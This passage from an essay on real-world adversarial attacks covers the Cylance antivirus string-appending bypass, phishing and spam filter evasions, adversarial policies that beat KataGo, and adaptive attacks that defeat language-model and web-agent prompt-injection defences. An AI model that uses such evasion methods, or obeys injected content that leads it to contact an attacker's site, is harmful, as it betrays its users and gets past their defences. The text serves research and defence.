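of all inputs. For one defended network in the paper, the threshold is 7.1%. Madry and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10, a loss of 7.9 points and a gain of 42.3, put it at about 16%. A spam filter easily faces that many hostile inputs, but a car's camera almost certainly doesn't. The formula treats all errors as equally costly, however, although an attacker can choose the most harmful ones.

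### Evidence from security products

Real attackers are easier to find in malware and spam than in photographs. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, argue that computer vision has almost no real adversaries, whereas a ransomware developer earns nothing if a detector stops the program. They think researchers prefer images partly because images are easier to attack. A picture is still valid after any change to a pixel, but changing one instruction in a program may break it. Carlini (2021), who had helped break many image defences, urged researchers in a talk to work on real systems.

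One such system, an antivirus product sold by Cylance, failed in July 2019. It used a neural network to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. Researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber found that the network relied heavily on the text strings inside a file and strongly favoured strings from one game. They added a selection of strings to the end of malicious files. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, this worked for all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The method was in effect a good-word attack, which Lowd and Meek had described for spam 14 years earlier.

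The bypass had a 50% success rate in Cylance's own tests, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), published by the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates responses to software flaws. Within three days of learning about the problem, Cylance released a patch that removed the features easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. The company said it had fully fixed the problem. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still get past the model by manipulating the remaining features, partly because it was a neural network, like the vision models that researchers had already fooled. The spam filters that failed in 2005 were linear, however, so a different kind of model might not have helped. The center advised developers to keep older methods, such as signatures and rules, alongside machine learning.

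In another 2019 case, researchers used the scores that Proofpoint's commercial spam filter recorded in email headers to train a copy of the filter and learn what scored well. According to the vulnerability database AVID (2023), they then got past the live system. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the flaw's severity as low. The company explains that it updates its spam rules every five minutes, that the copied score was only an intermediate one, and that most customers also use a second engine that adapts to each recipient. Proofpoint has an interest in this conclusion, but its last point resembles Paul Graham's argument for personal filters.

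To learn what criminals do, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, examined phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A security company's image-based detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in one month. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them until they had 100 that might be adversarial inputs. The most common tricks were restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). None of these requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used such tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

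The sample favours this conclusion because it contains only pages the detector was unsure about. A strong attack aims to make a detector confidently wrong, so such a page might never have reached the analysts. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in 2023, they said they could not prove the claim in their title. They had also found no incident involving gradients in a public database of AI failures, though victims may not know how an attacker made an input.

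Gradients solve only a small part of an attacker's problem, which more fully explains their absence from real attacks. Facebook checks for automated behaviour first, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity, and only then classifies the content of a post. A spammer has to get past every layer and usually can't tell which one blocked the last attempt. The first layer would probably block someone who sent thousands of test messages to estimate a gradient. In network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also calls gradient attacks impractical, because outsiders can neither see the model's gradients nor freely query it.

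Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest in which entrants tried to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries and finished on day 42. The third-placed contestant, working alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The winners had waited to see how others did, so 42 days overstates their effort. Still, a criminal would probably prefer the third-placed solution, even though researchers who judge attacks by the number of queries would rank it lower.

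Four leading security conferences published 88 papers on attacks or defences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used images and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

Other phishing studies mostly agree that simple evasions work, and not only against deep networks. Miao and colleagues (2023) found that an older technique still got past the logistic regression classifier in Google's phishing-page detector. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) tested seven detectors on more than 451,000 real phishing sites, where they performed 20.7% worse than on curated collections. Some attackers had only removed a login form or changed a logo's colours. Others had made logos and pages that the models processed much like harmless ones, which is closer to what researchers mean by an adversarial input.

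A phishing page has to fool a person as well as a detector. For *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), Yuan, Hao and colleagues asked 470 people to tell phishing pages from legitimate ones. Participants spotted phishing pages from the wild that had evaded a commercial detector more easily than ordinary phishing pages. The researchers also made four kinds of altered phishing page that evaded a random forest, and three fooled people about as well as unaltered phishing pages did. Added typos gave the fourth kind away, while people tended to overlook a completely new background. An attacker may therefore have a reason to make changes inconspicuous, but the number of altered pixels does not reliably predict what people notice.

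### One search, many attackers

The economic argument explains which attacks are easiest now, but a laborious search for errors can still be worthwhile, because one skilled person can do it and others can copy the result. Skylight's researchers had to analyse Cylance's product in detail, but the CERT Coordination Center warned that an unsophisticated attacker could then exploit the flaw by adding text to a file.

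A search may also find failures that years of ordinary use have missed. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals have played against it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a serious weakness that, as far as they know, none of those players had exploited.

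### A weak player beats a superhuman one

KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A tree search then explores how the game might continue, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself. The attackers could run its network on any position but could not see its weights or gradients. They trained an opponent as follows:

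1. Freeze a copy of KataGo and have the adversary play many games against it.
2. When the adversary looks ahead, use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Train the adversary only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
4. Begin with an early, weak version of KataGo, and move on to stronger versions and more search as the adversary starts to win.

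The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

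The researchers repeated the attack against the repaired version of KataGo and got a second adversary, trained with about 14% as much computation as KataGo. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games the adversary won |
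|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows of the table show KataGo with the extra rule about passing, and the last two show it without. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary loses to amateurs and has learned hardly anything about Go except how to exploit KataGo.

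A person can learn the attack because it doesn't depend on a precise sequence of moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but people who understood the attack beat both. In this case, the automated attack's low transfer rate greatly understated how widely programs shared the weakness.

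### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions like those in the ring attack to start 0.08% of its training games. The adversary's win rate against the new networks dropped steadily, but after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it began winning again.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later networks from this programme and two defences of their own. For one defence, they trained an attacker and KataGo in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker. The first row of the table shows Wang and colleagues' result.

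| Version of KataGo | New attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| after nine rounds | ring, by the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| after nine rounds | ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

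In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from taking a stone back. This attack took 6% of the computation used to train its target. The separately trained attacker in the last row took less than 5%.

After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds but still lost to new versions of the same trick. People can hardly tell these versions apart and find them about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general danger. Adversarial training has the same limitation in image networks.

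The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, with a vision transformer. The resulting program played at a professional level and also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore ruled out the convolutional design as the cause. They suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against itself may never reach such positions.

Go should favour defenders. The attacker can only make legal moves, KataGo is far better than any human, and playing well against an adversary doesn't conflict with playing well in general. The results also avoid the main objection to research on small pixel changes, since they involve no perturbation budget and a person can carry out the attack by hand. They support the worry about learned objectives too, because KataGo's estimate of who is winning is a learned score, and an optimiser found positions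 where that score was badly wrong. However, the attackers could practise without limit against a copy of KataGo that never changed, a large advantage that an operator could deny them.

### More skill and longer search

Greater average skill did not make KataGo safe from a weak opponent. More search helped. Against the version without the passing rule, the ring attack won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million. KataGo therefore needed about 2,400 times as much search to win roughly a quarter of its games, and a single move at that setting takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so the attacker's true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

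Search appears to work better when combined with adversarial training. Against the May 2023 network, the retrained attacker's win rate fell from 47% at 4,096 visits to 17.5% at 100,000, though the second figure comes from only 40 games. Wang and colleagues also found that each gain in win rate against the retrained networks took more computation, and thought that much more of this training might eventually make attacks require too much computation to be practical. Tree search in a board game is only loosely comparable to a language model's reasoning, because KataGo can use the rules to compute exactly where each move leads.

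### Defences for language models

Adaptive attacks have beaten defences for language models, as they earlier beat the image defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used them to get past 12 language-model defences. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 defence set-ups for AI agents that use websites, and its adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

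Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that researchers are in a worse position with language models than they were with image classifiers. A tester of an image classifier can set a limit on how much the attacker may alter the image, then check whether the label changed. With a language model, an attacker may rewrite the whole input, and people disagree about which answers count as harmful. Text is also harder to optimise than pixels, so a failed attack is weaker evidence that a defence works. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of research may bring little real progress.

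An attack's success can be easier to measure when the target is an agent, because the failure can be an action rather than a written answer that someone has to judge. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed a specific act, such as requesting a file from the attacker's site, which a server log can confirm. A log can't show whether a written answer was harmful or that a stronger attacker would have failed.
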